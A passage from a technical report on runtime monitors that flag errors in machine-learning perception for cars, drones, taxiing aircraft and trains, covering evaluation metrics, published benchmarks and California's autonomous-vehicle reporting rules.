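If both lists are empty, the monitor reports agreement, so a person whom both sensors miss causes no alarm.

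**Inconsistency over time.** A real pedestrian does not vanish for a tenth of a second. The software can therefore track each object and calculate a flicker rate:

F = frames in which the object vanishes and later returns / all frames between its first and last detection.

If the detector finds a person in 95 of 100 successive frames, including the first and last, that person's flicker rate is 5%. The rate is undefined for people the detector never finds.

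**Estimated accuracy on unlabelled data.** If the confidence scores c are well calibrated, their average over n detections estimates the share that are correct:

estimated precision = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

This covers only the objects that the detector reported, not the people it missed. Engineers can also work backwards from a monitor's alarm rate. Suppose that in tests the monitor rejected a share s of the wrong outputs and a share f of the correct ones. With an error rate e, the alarm rate is a = s·e + f·(1 − e), and therefore

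e = (a − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.8, f = 0.05 and alarms on 12.5% of images, the estimated error rate is 10%. Both methods assume that the figures from the test set still hold on the road, which becomes doubtful when conditions change.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs because engineers hope these are the ones the network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong outputs, because unusual inputs and wrong outputs often don't coincide. Their network, which sorts small photographs into classes such as cat, truck and frog, still recognised a cat after they had greatly brightened the picture, but it misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would have rejected the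 correct output for the cat and accepted the wrong one for the frog.

In their tests, the network correctly classified 93.7% of the original pictures and 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of three. In a test set with equal numbers of both, a monitor that rejected every brightened picture and no others would catch 88% of the errors. But the network would have classified more than half of the rejected pictures correctly.

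Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unusual inputs for 54 combinations of dataset and network. Even when the unusual pictures showed classes the network had never learnt, so that its answer had to be wrong, the median detector caught less than 93% of all errors because it missed those on ordinary pictures. The results were worse for altered pictures. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking for detecting unusual inputs also differed from the ranking for detecting errors, so a monitor's success at the first task is a poor reason to choose it for the second.

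The difference affects which claim in a safety case an indicator can test. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and later used on people in winter clothes. A count of unusual inputs should rise in winter, and it would test the claim that the training data represent the ODD. Testing the separate claim that the detector does not miss more people when they wear coats requires an indicator of wrong outputs.

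*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the network's internal description of the scene. EASA's guidance calls this description the "situation representation" and distinguishes monitoring it from monitoring the input or the output. The monitor checks whether the description contains the features on which the network normally bases its answer. If they are absent, it discards the output, even if the image looks normal and the confidence is high.

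In railway maintenance, an unusual input can be the defect that the component has to find. Deutsche Bahn is developing a robot that photographs the underside of high-speed trains. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) shows a torn electrical connection that received a high anomaly score because it looks unlike the intact ones. Dirt on the camera might also raise the score, so the robot would need a separate monitor for its own condition. Walter and Hegemann plan a shadow experiment in which the robot and a human worker inspect the same trains. They have not yet decided whether a defect that only the robot finds may offset one that it misses.

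### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejected every output would catch all errors, but it would also stop the vehicle from moving. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes three measures. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose component is always right. Availability cost is how much less of its mission the system completes because of the monitor.

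In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every unnecessary rejection equally costly. For n images,

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n.

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate.

A monitor can score well on recorded data and still miss most of the dangerous errors. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 90 of these and 45 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 90% and its precision 67%. Suppose also that only 10 of the errors would lead to a collision, because the other 90 involve people on the far pavement. The 10 dangerous errors occur in low sun, which also impairs the monitor, so it catches only 2 of them. If the car brakes at every alarm, it brakes unnecessarily 133 times out of 135.

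| Measure | Counting every error | Counting only errors that would cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Residual hazard | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Availability cost | 0.045 | 0.133 |

Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated test of emergency braking. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, sensor faults or other disturbances affected the camera image. When scored on individual images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by only 0.065. It prevented about 4 of 8 collisions, but reduced availability by 80% when scored on what happened to the car.

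Availability fell sharply because the car stopped at the first alarm and stayed there, so a single false alarm was enough to end the journey. The monitor rejected about one in 12 of the images that the detector had processed correctly, and a run lasted 220 images. A false-alarm rate that seems low for single images can therefore be far too high for a vehicle that processes several images a second.

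### The drone emergency-landing evaluation

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) reports the same effect with real photographs. A drone flying over a city at about 50 metres develops a fault and must choose where to land by parachute. A network labels every pixel of a reduced-resolution camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the software proposes landing zones that contain no roads, cars or buildings. The monitor checks the best zone again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds any of these. If it rejects all the zones, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

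Guerin and colleagues tested this on 70 labelled images, both unaltered and with five kinds of disturbance. They scored each landing zone's hazard as 1 if the zone contained anything forbidden and at most 0.5 otherwise. The safety gain is how much the monitor lowered this score on average. They compared the full-resolution check with a stricter version that also used dropout and rejected zones when the network was unsure whether a pixel was safe.

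| Images | Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Original | Stricter version | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 |
| Shifted pixels | Full-resolution check | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | Stricter version | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | Full-resolution check | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
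| Motion blur | Stricter version | 96.6% | 54.1% | 0.008 |

In all three conditions, the stricter monitor catches more unsafe zones but improves safety less, so an engineer who compared the monitors by sensitivity alone would choose the wrong one. When the stricter monitor rejects a good zone, the drone has to use a worse one or land wherever it is. With motion blur, the monitor catches nearly every unsafe zone but also rejects half the safe ones, so it hardly improves the landing.

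Dropout helped little. On the original images, adding it to the full-resolution check increased the safety gain from 0.144 to 0.148, a negligible difference with 70 images, and the checking time from about 2 seconds to 35. Guerin and colleagues suspect that the network had too few dropout layers for the method to work properly.

Dario and colleagues have since applied the three measures to about 30 times as many images, so their estimates of detection performance are much more reliable. But they calculate the measures for single images and do not model what the aircraft does after an alarm. Their benchmark therefore does not test whether the drone evaluation's main result, that a more sensitive monitor can make the system less safe, holds for newer detectors.

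### The camera and lidar function monitor

Aslam and colleagues tested their monitor, which compares camera and lidar detections, in three laboratory scenes with a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. The monitor raised an alarm when only the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the region of interest. It raised no alarm when the dummy stood outside the region, or when both sensors detected a traffic light inside it. The monitor worked as intended in all three scenes, but these are too few to estimate a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

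The two channels were also not fully independent, because both used the same type of neural network and took the distances to objects from the lidar camera's measurements. An error in those measurements could make both lists wrong in the same way, and the monitor would then report that they agree.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) extends the approach with a second monitor for unfamiliar objects and behaviour, and records the scenes that either monitor flags so that engineers can retrain the network. The evaluation is still qualitative, covers each monitor separately, and does not validate the automatic switch to a simpler fallback system. A company could use the recorded scenes to improve its detector, but would itself have to measure the normal rate of disagreement before setting a threshold.

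### Benchmarks from 2026

Dario and colleagues trained a small version of the detector YOLOv5 to find runways in synthetic images and tested it on 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They added three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the ODD, the second checks the four image properties, and the third checks whether the network's internal features lie in the range typical of correct detections.

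The published safety gains and availability costs also give the share of rejected images that contained an error:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other and together catch about half the errors. However, the last column shows that only the monitor of internal features is clearly better than random selection. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would contain an error. The first two monitors barely exceed that, and the difference could be chance, so they contribute almost nothing as warnings of wrong outputs on these images. The position check is still worthwhile, because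 an aircraft outside its ODD should not rely on the detector even if the detector happens to be right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too high for use in safety-critical systems.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) obtained better results by training monitors on examples of failure. They studied LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around a car, and VAD, which plans the car's path from camera images. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

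| Information the monitor uses | LaneSegNet: inaccurate lane map | VAD: path more than 2 metres off on average |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of internal features from the training data | 0.64 to 0.73 | – |
| Internal features, trained on failures | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs, trained on failures (for VAD, also the car's motion and driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the outputs did not produce a statistically clear improvement for either network. For VAD, the comparison is partly circular because the planned path is used both to define the failure and to predict it. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other kinds of failure, such as touching the edge of the road, and again found no clear benefit from the internal features.

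If this also holds for pedestrian detectors, fleet operators and regulators could monitor a component through its outputs without asking the supplier for access to the network. Dario and colleagues did find useful information in internal features, but did not compare these features with a monitor trained on outputs.

Even monitors with these scores miss many errors. After the output-based monitor had discarded the riskiest 40% of LaneSegNet's images, the lane map was still too inaccurate in 23% of the rest. The monitors were also trained on labelled failures from the same dataset as the test images. They might miss kinds of failure that appear only after release, such as errors caused by a new type of road marking.

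*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for a newer kind of disagreement, between the reasoning that some driving models write out and the path they then plan. For example, a model might write that the car should yield and then plan a path that accelerates, which indicates an error. The benchmark uses recorded pairs of reasoning and path from one such model, Alpamayo 1.5, in a simulator. The researchers chose the pairs for variety, so the alarm rates do not apply to ordinary driving. They also state that their results cannot show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

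### From single alarms to a trend

A monitor that is too unreliable to trigger a stop in a car could still help track a detector's performance across a fleet. If it raises false alarms on a steady 8% of images, a rise in its total alarm rate over several weeks may mean that the detector is getting worse. Guérin and colleagues mention that the rate of out-of-distribution inputs in consecutive data could reveal a drop in performance, but they do not test the idea. The benchmarks by Dario and colleagues and by Advani and colleagues use fixed sets of images and do not follow a fleet over time.

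In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the runway images in 15 ways to imitate bad weather and faulty cameras. The sum of the safety gain and the availability cost is the alarm rate, which an airline could observe without ground truth.

| Images | True error rate | Alarms from image properties | Alarms from internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 17% |
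| Fog, heavy | 29% | 95% | 17% |
| Noise, light | 32% | 100% | 15% |
| Noise, heavy | 82% | 100% | 13% |

An airline that tracked only the image properties would see no change when frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate. In heavy fog, alarms would increase fivefold even though errors rose by less than half. Alarms based on the internal features are more dependable, since their rate rose in all 15 cases. Over a few thousand images, even the smallest of these increases would probably be distinguishable from random variation.

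However, the size of the increase is misleading. The formula for estimating the error rate from alarms uses the monitor's rejection rates on the original images, which were 19.8% for wrong outputs and 8.3% for correct ones. It gives an error rate of 76% for medium frosted blur, about twice the true figure, and 43% for heavy noise, about half the true figure. The noise also disrupted the monitor, which rejected 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones.

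In a real fleet, conditions would also change for harmless reasons. Alarms may rise every November because the sun is lower, and this rise could hide alarms caused by a dirty lens. Comparing alarms recorded in the same weather and at the same time of day, as CUBICS does with successes and failures, would reduce this problem but leave fewer images for each comparison.

Methods that estimate accuracy over a stretch of driving may suit this task better than alarms for single images. Advani and colleagues cite LanePerf, which estimates lane-detection performance over segments of several frames and so could track a decline over time. But it too would need regular checks against ground truth, because the relationship between estimated and true accuracy may change with the conditions.

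Such checks are practical if the fleet keeps its recordings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a detector's recall from 0.90 to 0.85, engineers need about 320 independent pedestrians with known ground truth. People could label that many every week. They would have to search randomly chosen images in full, because a sample of images with alarms or detections would leave out pedestrians that both the detector and the monitor missed.

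## Simulation tests of how early a monitor warns

Researchers test monitors in driving and flight simulators because a labelled recording can show whether a monitor flags a detector's errors, but not whether those errors would have caused a crash. They let a simulated vehicle run until it crashes, leaves its lane or finishes the route, and they log every alarm. After hundreds of runs, they can calculate the monitor's sensitivity, lead time and false-alarm rate.

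The results depend on what counts as a timely alarm. Researchers often choose a window, such as the 3 seconds before a crash, and label every camera frame inside it as dangerous and all others as safe. An alarm 5 seconds before the crash is then a false alarm if they score each frame separately, but a success with a long lead time if they score whole runs. Scoring whole runs can make random alarms look good, because a monitor that often raises false alarms will probably raise one before the crash.

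### Monitors that look for unfamiliar images

Stocco and colleagues introduced an early monitor of this kind, SelfOracle, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Trained only on normal driving, the autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the average squared difference between the n pixels x of the original and the pixels x̂ of the reconstruction,

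E = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

and raises an alarm when E exceeds a threshold.

SelfOracle still predicted failures fairly well about 6 seconds in advance. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because they designed the test tracks so that the disturbances increased smoothly. If fog thickens over a minute until the car leaves the road, the image 6 seconds before the failure is almost as foggy as the last one. A monitor that measured only fog would appear to predict that failure, but it would give no early warning of sudden glare at the end of a tunnel.

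*DeepGuard* (2021) also uses reconstruction error and aims to prevent collisions with other vehicles at the roadside. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) instead uses maps of the image regions that most influenced the steering network. A second network predicted steering errors of more than 5 degrees better from these maps than from the camera images. ThirdEye (2022), by Stocco and colleagues, similarly calculates its score from a network's attention maps. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tests uncertainty signals against SelfOracle and ThirdEye as baselines.

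All these monitors focus on the learned component, but not every error it makes endangers the vehicle (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024, *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*).

### Predicting collisions from the whole driving system

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) monitored the messages that pass between the parts of a driving system. They used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Twenty times a second, the monitor receives the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. A small neural network uses the last five sets of messages to estimate the risk of a collision within 3 seconds. Each estimate takes about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

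The tests covered two situations. On a motorway, six other vehicles overtook, cut in or braked suddenly. At an intersection without protected turns, five vehicles crossed or turned in front of the car. Cheng and colleagues varied speeds, positions and timing at random, trained the monitor on six hours of simulation for each situation, and tested it on most of another six hours.

They compared it with two rule-based indicators, time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances. The third comparison was an autoencoder inspired by SelfOracle, which received the same messages as EvoEye instead of images. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of safe frames. The published precision and recall figures also reveal how many safe runs had an alarm:

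| Situation | Monitor | Crashes with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | EvoEye | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 4.2 s |
| Motorway | Autoencoder | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 | – |
| Motorway | RSS | 3 of 25 | 7 of 50 | – |
| Motorway | Time to collision | 0 of 25 | 0 of 50 | – |
| Intersection | EvoEye | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 2.8 s |
| Intersection | Autoencoder | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 | 3.7 s |
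| Intersection | RSS | 32 of 99 | 8 of 33 | – |
| Intersection | Time to collision | 99 of 99 | 33 of 33 | 1.1 s |

Cheng and colleagues describe EvoEye's detection as nearly complete and its warnings as timely. But it also raised an alarm in 84% of the safe motorway runs, so an alarm at some point in a run is only weak evidence that the run will end in a crash.

The false alarms also cast doubt on the lead time of 4.2 seconds. The dangerous window covers only the last 3 seconds, so the first alarm in most motorway crashes came in frames that Cheng and colleagues had labelled safe. Some of these alarms may have been early signs of the crash, and others were probably coincidences. Cheng and colleagues make the same objection to RSS, which flagged only safe frames in the three motorway crashes it "detected".

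EvoEye is clearly better than the alternatives when scored on single frames, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the motorway and 0.92 at the intersection, against at most 0.60 and 0.86 for the others. Stricter settings reduce the false alarms. With a target of flagging 1% of safe frames and a requirement of three consecutive flagged frames, EvoEye raised an alarm in 19 of 50 safe runs on the motorway and 2 of 33 at the intersection. At these settings, it caught 16 of 25 crashes on the motorway and 55 of 99 at the intersection.

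All these results are for the monitor before EvoEye's "self-evolution" step, in which the software looks for simulated situations where the monitor's estimates are most wrong, runs variations of them, and retrains the monitor after every 20 runs. Six more hours of simulation chosen this way raised the share of dangerous frames detected from 49% to 56% on the motorway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. The same amount of randomly chosen simulation lowered it to 43% on the motorway and raised it to 70% at the intersection. Choosing training runs by the monitor's errors therefore seems worthwhile, though Cheng and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times.

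An EvoEye alarm, like a count of hard braking, does not show that the learned component is at fault. The monitor also receives no data on vehicles that Apollo's perception software never detects.

### Forecasting the distance to a limit

Sharifi and colleagues forecast a measurable safety margin instead of a collision. Their main example is TinyTaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline, much like the network in Denney and Pai's taxiing example. If the aircraft may stray at most 5 metres, the margin at time t is

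y(t) = |distance from the centreline| − 5 m,

and a value of zero or more is a violation.

A forecasting model receives the recent values of y, the network's recent outputs and operating conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. For each of the next 3 seconds, it predicts the possible values of y and their probabilities. The monitor can raise an alarm when the median forecast reaches zero or, more cautiously, when the 99.5th percentile does. For example, if an aircraft is 4.2 metres from the centreline, with a median forecast of 4.6 metres and a 99.5th percentile of 5.3 metres, only the cautious setting raises an alarm.

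Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxi runs in the flight simulator X-Plane and also set a limit of 5 degrees for the aircraft's heading. For cars, they reused recordings from the ThirdEye experiments, in which a network steered around a simulated track in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The best of their four forecasting models gave these results:

| Limit | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
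|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5 m from centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft, 5 m from centreline | 99.5th percentile | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft, heading 5° off | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft, heading 5° off | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car, 5 m from centreline | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car, 5 m from centreline | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

Most of the predictions behind the near-perfect results in the first two rows were probably easy and gave no early warning, because the aircraft was already beyond the limit and would still be there 3 seconds later. In many runs, the network mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres to the side for the centreline, and the aircraft kept following it. The published error counts imply about 48,600 forecasts with a violation, or about 47 for each run that had any. The test part of an average run lasted about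 40 seconds, with roughly one forecast per second, so the aircraft must usually have been beyond the limit for almost all of that time.

Heading violations were much shorter, with about five such forecasts per affected run, so they are a better test. The cautious setting predicted 93% of them, but more than two thirds of its alarms were false, which is roughly one false alarm every 17 seconds of taxiing.

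Sharifi and colleagues also trained the models on the earlier part of each run and tested them on the last fifth of the same run. The results therefore do not show how well the models would forecast a run they had never seen. When the researchers extended the forecast from 3 to 12 seconds, accuracy generally fell, and a different model performed best. The method needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, for example from GPS. If that signal is accurate enough, an operator could use it to check the network directly.

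### Monitors that intervene

In the tests so far, the vehicle kept going after an alarm. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center, presents a monitor that can switch a taxiing aircraft to a second network or to a conventional fallback.

They first used their analysis software, SYSAI, to find where the networks fail. SYSAI picks conditions near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe operation, runs them in X-Plane, and uses each result to choose the next run. One network worked well in the morning and best around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m. Its developers had trained it only on images from 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. Dirt on the lens did little harm in most places but caused failures in a few. A second network performed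 worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

He and Schumann turned these findings into some of the monitor's 28 rules, all of which can be checked without ground truth. For example, the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., and it must switch to the second network if dirt covers a critical part of the image. The aircraft violates another rule if it is near the right edge of the runway and keeps pointing further right for 10 seconds.

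The waiting time prevents false alarms but shortens the warning. At 25 knots and 5 degrees off course, an aircraft moves about 11 metres sideways in 10 seconds, more than twice the limit that Sharifi and colleagues set. In an earlier version of the work, He and Schumann also require the image to stay blurred for 10 seconds before the system switches networks. They report neither detection rates nor lead times, so it is unclear whether the rules would trigger soon enough.

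The German rail project KI-LOK measured the effect of intervening, but not the lead time. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train in a shunting yard whose network reads stop and permission signals. A formal model, a mathematical description of the yard and the permitted movements, controls the train. Its position check ignores detected signals where the map shows none, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one. A separate certificate checker rejects any detection it cannot confirm with conventional image processing.

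| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation (of 500) | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 500 |
| Certificate checker | 63.2% | 2,335 | 0 |
| Position check | 82.8% | 9,155 | 20,611 |
| Both | 63.0% | 2,094 | 0 |

Without safeguards, no run was dangerous, because the train stopped at the first false stop signal and stayed there. With the position check, the train could complete the route, but 17% of runs were dangerous. Adding the certificate checker removed every false detection but raised the share of dangerous runs to 37%.

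Gruteser and colleagues traced the increase to correct detections that the checker had rejected. Suppose the network recognises a permission signal in the shunting yard, which satisfies the position check, and the signal then changes to stop. If the checker rejects the new detection, it discards the warning and the train drives past the stop signal. The drone evaluation had already shown that a stricter monitor can make a system less safe by rejecting good outputs.

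### Seconds and weeks of warning

A few seconds are enough for some fallback manoeuvres. EvoEye's median lead time at the intersection was 2.8 seconds, in which a car braking at 6 metres per second squared loses about 60 km/h. Time to collision gave 1.1 seconds, in which the same car loses only 24 km/h. But half the crashes came with less warning than the median, and the shortest lead times matter most for deciding whether a manoeuvre is feasible. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether braking at the alarm would have prevented the crashes.

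Sharifi and colleagues allow 3 seconds for a person to take over, which would use all of EvoEye's median warning time at the intersection. A few seconds of warning can only slightly reduce the impact speed of a train that takes about 44 seconds to stop from 160 km/h.

Counting a monitor's alarms may not give a company the weeks of warning it needs to restrict its fleet or retrain a network, even if the monitor gives each car several seconds of warning. Suppose a fleet's monitor raises 1,000 alarms a week, of which 20 precede a dangerous situation. If the detector deteriorates and those 20 alarms double to 40, the total rises only to 1,020. The weekly total typically varies by about 32 in either direction by chance, so the company would probably miss the increase.

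Conversely, an indicator can give weeks of warning without predicting any particular failure. For example, an airline could use He and Schumann's map of critical dirt positions to count how many of its aircraft have dirt in those parts of the image, and clean the cameras more often if the number grows. Their time-of-day rule gives a warning before the aircraft starts to move.

None of these simulation studies tested warnings over a period of weeks. Researchers could do this by simulating thousands of taxi runs as dirt slowly accumulates, then counting the runs between the indicator's alarm and the first run in which the aircraft veers off the runway. At 3 minutes a run, 10,000 runs would take about three weeks on one computer, or about a day on 20. The result would depend on how realistically the simulation modeled the accumulation of dirt.

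### How far the results transfer to service

Crashes are very frequent in the simulations. At 20 frames a second, EvoEye's motorway test had 25 crashes in about 27 minutes, and the intersection test had 99 in about 25 minutes. If one cut-in in 10,000 led to a crash and the monitor behaved as it did at its strictest motorway setting, only about one alarm in 6,000 would precede a crash. The true proportion might be higher, because even the safe test runs came from situations designed to be dangerous, and ordinary traffic may trigger fewer false alarms. Researchers could correct for the excess of dangerous situations by weighting each one by how often it occurs in real traffic, as in accelerated testing, but Cheng and colleagues did not.

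Thresholds may not transfer either. Cheng and colleagues set EvoEye's thresholds using 25 separate motorway runs, only 6 of which ended in a crash. In the test, the monitor flagged about 7% of safe frames at the threshold intended to flag 5%, and almost 2% at the one intended to flag 1%, even though the simulator and the type of situation were the same. A company would have to set the thresholds again with data from its own vehicles.

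The images and faults are also simplified. Cheng and colleagues had Apollo process simulated sensor data, so the test includes its perception errors and is more realistic than one that gives it the correct positions. But a detector may make different errors on real images. In the taxiing and lane-keeping data that Sharifi and colleagues used, the weather stayed the same throughout each run, so the tests did not include a sudden change in weather. Gruteser and colleagues used real video images but picked them at random to match the train's position, so successive images did not form a continuous journey. Each simulation step also had a 25% chance of changing something in the yard, such as a signal. This probably made the dangerous change from "proceed" to "stop" far more common than it would be in service.

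Weaknesses found in a simulator are likely to transfer to real operation better than rates measured there. A real aircraft also casts a shadow on the runway in the afternoon, and an airline can test its network under those conditions before allowing its use at that time of day. A railway can photograph its own stop signals and count how many the certificate checker rejects.

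## Road fleet records: disengagements, near misses and crashes

Researchers can simulate as many crashes as they want, but they need road records to check whether an indicator tracks what happens in traffic. The records from automated fleets cover disengagements, near misses and crashes. Disengagements have been publicly reported the longest, but California has stopped collecting reports of them.

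### What California's disengagement reports counted

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report their mileage and disengagements every year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take over for safety. The last full report covers more than 9 million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

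Researchers liked these reports because disengagements are far more common than crashes. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes over 1.1 million miles, or about 127 disengagements per crash. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to mistakes or late decisions by the machine-learning system. The reports therefore contained some information about learned components, but the classification relied on the companies' own brief descriptions. A list of causes also does not show that a rise in disengagements comes before a rise in crashes.

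In practice, the companies also decided what counted as a disengagement. In the first part of its 2018 reporting year, Apple reported 76,557 disengagements over about 23,600 miles, more than three per mile. In July it began reporting only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic offence. It listed 28 over the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The rate fell by a factor of about 6,500, and nearly all of that drop must have come from the new definition.

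Route choice has a smaller effect that is harder to spot. Suppose a car disengages once in 2,000 miles in the city and once in 20,000 on the motorway. If the company moves from 80% city driving to 20%, the average distance between disengagements rises from about 2,400 miles to 7,100 with no change to the software. The DMV says the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

Disengagements also depend on the test driver's judgement. In *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, Antonsson (2024) objects that the counts are subjective, not repeatable, and affected by the company's instructions to its drivers. Antonsson works for Streetscope, which sells a rival measure, but the objection is sound. A company can lower its count by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which improves its published record but makes its testing more dangerous. A company with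 cautious drivers, meanwhile, looks less safe than it is.

The disengagement count is far less useful without a test driver. Nearly half of the 9 million test miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so nobody in the car could take over when it misjudged something. Commercial services did not have to report disengagements, although Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025.

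### What California requires now

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect at once and others were to follow over the next few months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies no longer report disengagements. They report these data instead:

| Report | What counts | When it applies |
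|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person retrieves or drives it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Braking event | The vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
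| Distance | Miles driven | Testing and deployment |
| Crash | Any crash that the federal reporting order covers | Testing and deployment |

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies and other stakeholders had asked for the system-failure report instead, to avoid burdensome reporting of events unrelated to safety.

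The new category may leave out some of the most useful takeovers. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is not slowing down for a pedestrian. Every part of the car may be working as designed, but the detector has never learnt to recognise a person carrying a large box. Whether this is a system failure depends on how the company interprets "degraded" performance. If the company classifies the takeover as a precaution, the state receives no report of it.

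Braking events are a better choice because they are defined by the car's motion. The company must also report what type of object the car perceived when it braked. Repeated emergency stops for objects that turn out to be shadows or steam would point to a fault in the perception system.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to submit the braking events of the previous 12 months. Once the company has the permit, it no longer has to report these events for its commercial vehicles, so the duty ends when exposure becomes large. The speed limit of 35 mph also excludes most residential streets, where a car is more likely to meet pedestrians.

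A fixed threshold also gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second counts as a reportable event, but braking at 4.9 m/s² for two seconds does not, even though the car loses about three times as much speed. A developer could therefore eliminate most reportable events by capping ordinary braking at 4.9 m/s². The car would then need 14.7 metres to stop from 12 metres per second (27 mph), compared with 12 metres at 6 m/s², so the indicator would improve even though the car would stop closer to people.

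The definition of an immobilisation also leaves out some long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Under the new rule, a stop counts only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car, so a car that blocks a street for ten minutes and then drives on is not counted.

### Measuring a near miss

Traffic engineers had used near misses to assess safety for decades before automated cars arrived. Their most common surrogate safety measure is time to collision (TTC), which John Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the predicted time until two road users collide if neither changes speed or path. Post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrowly two road users missed each other, as the time between one leaving a spot and the other reaching it.

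For example, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into its path 24 metres ahead. The pedestrian needs 3 seconds to get clear.

- **Time to collision:** 24 / 12 = 2 seconds. Without a reaction, the car would hit the pedestrian.
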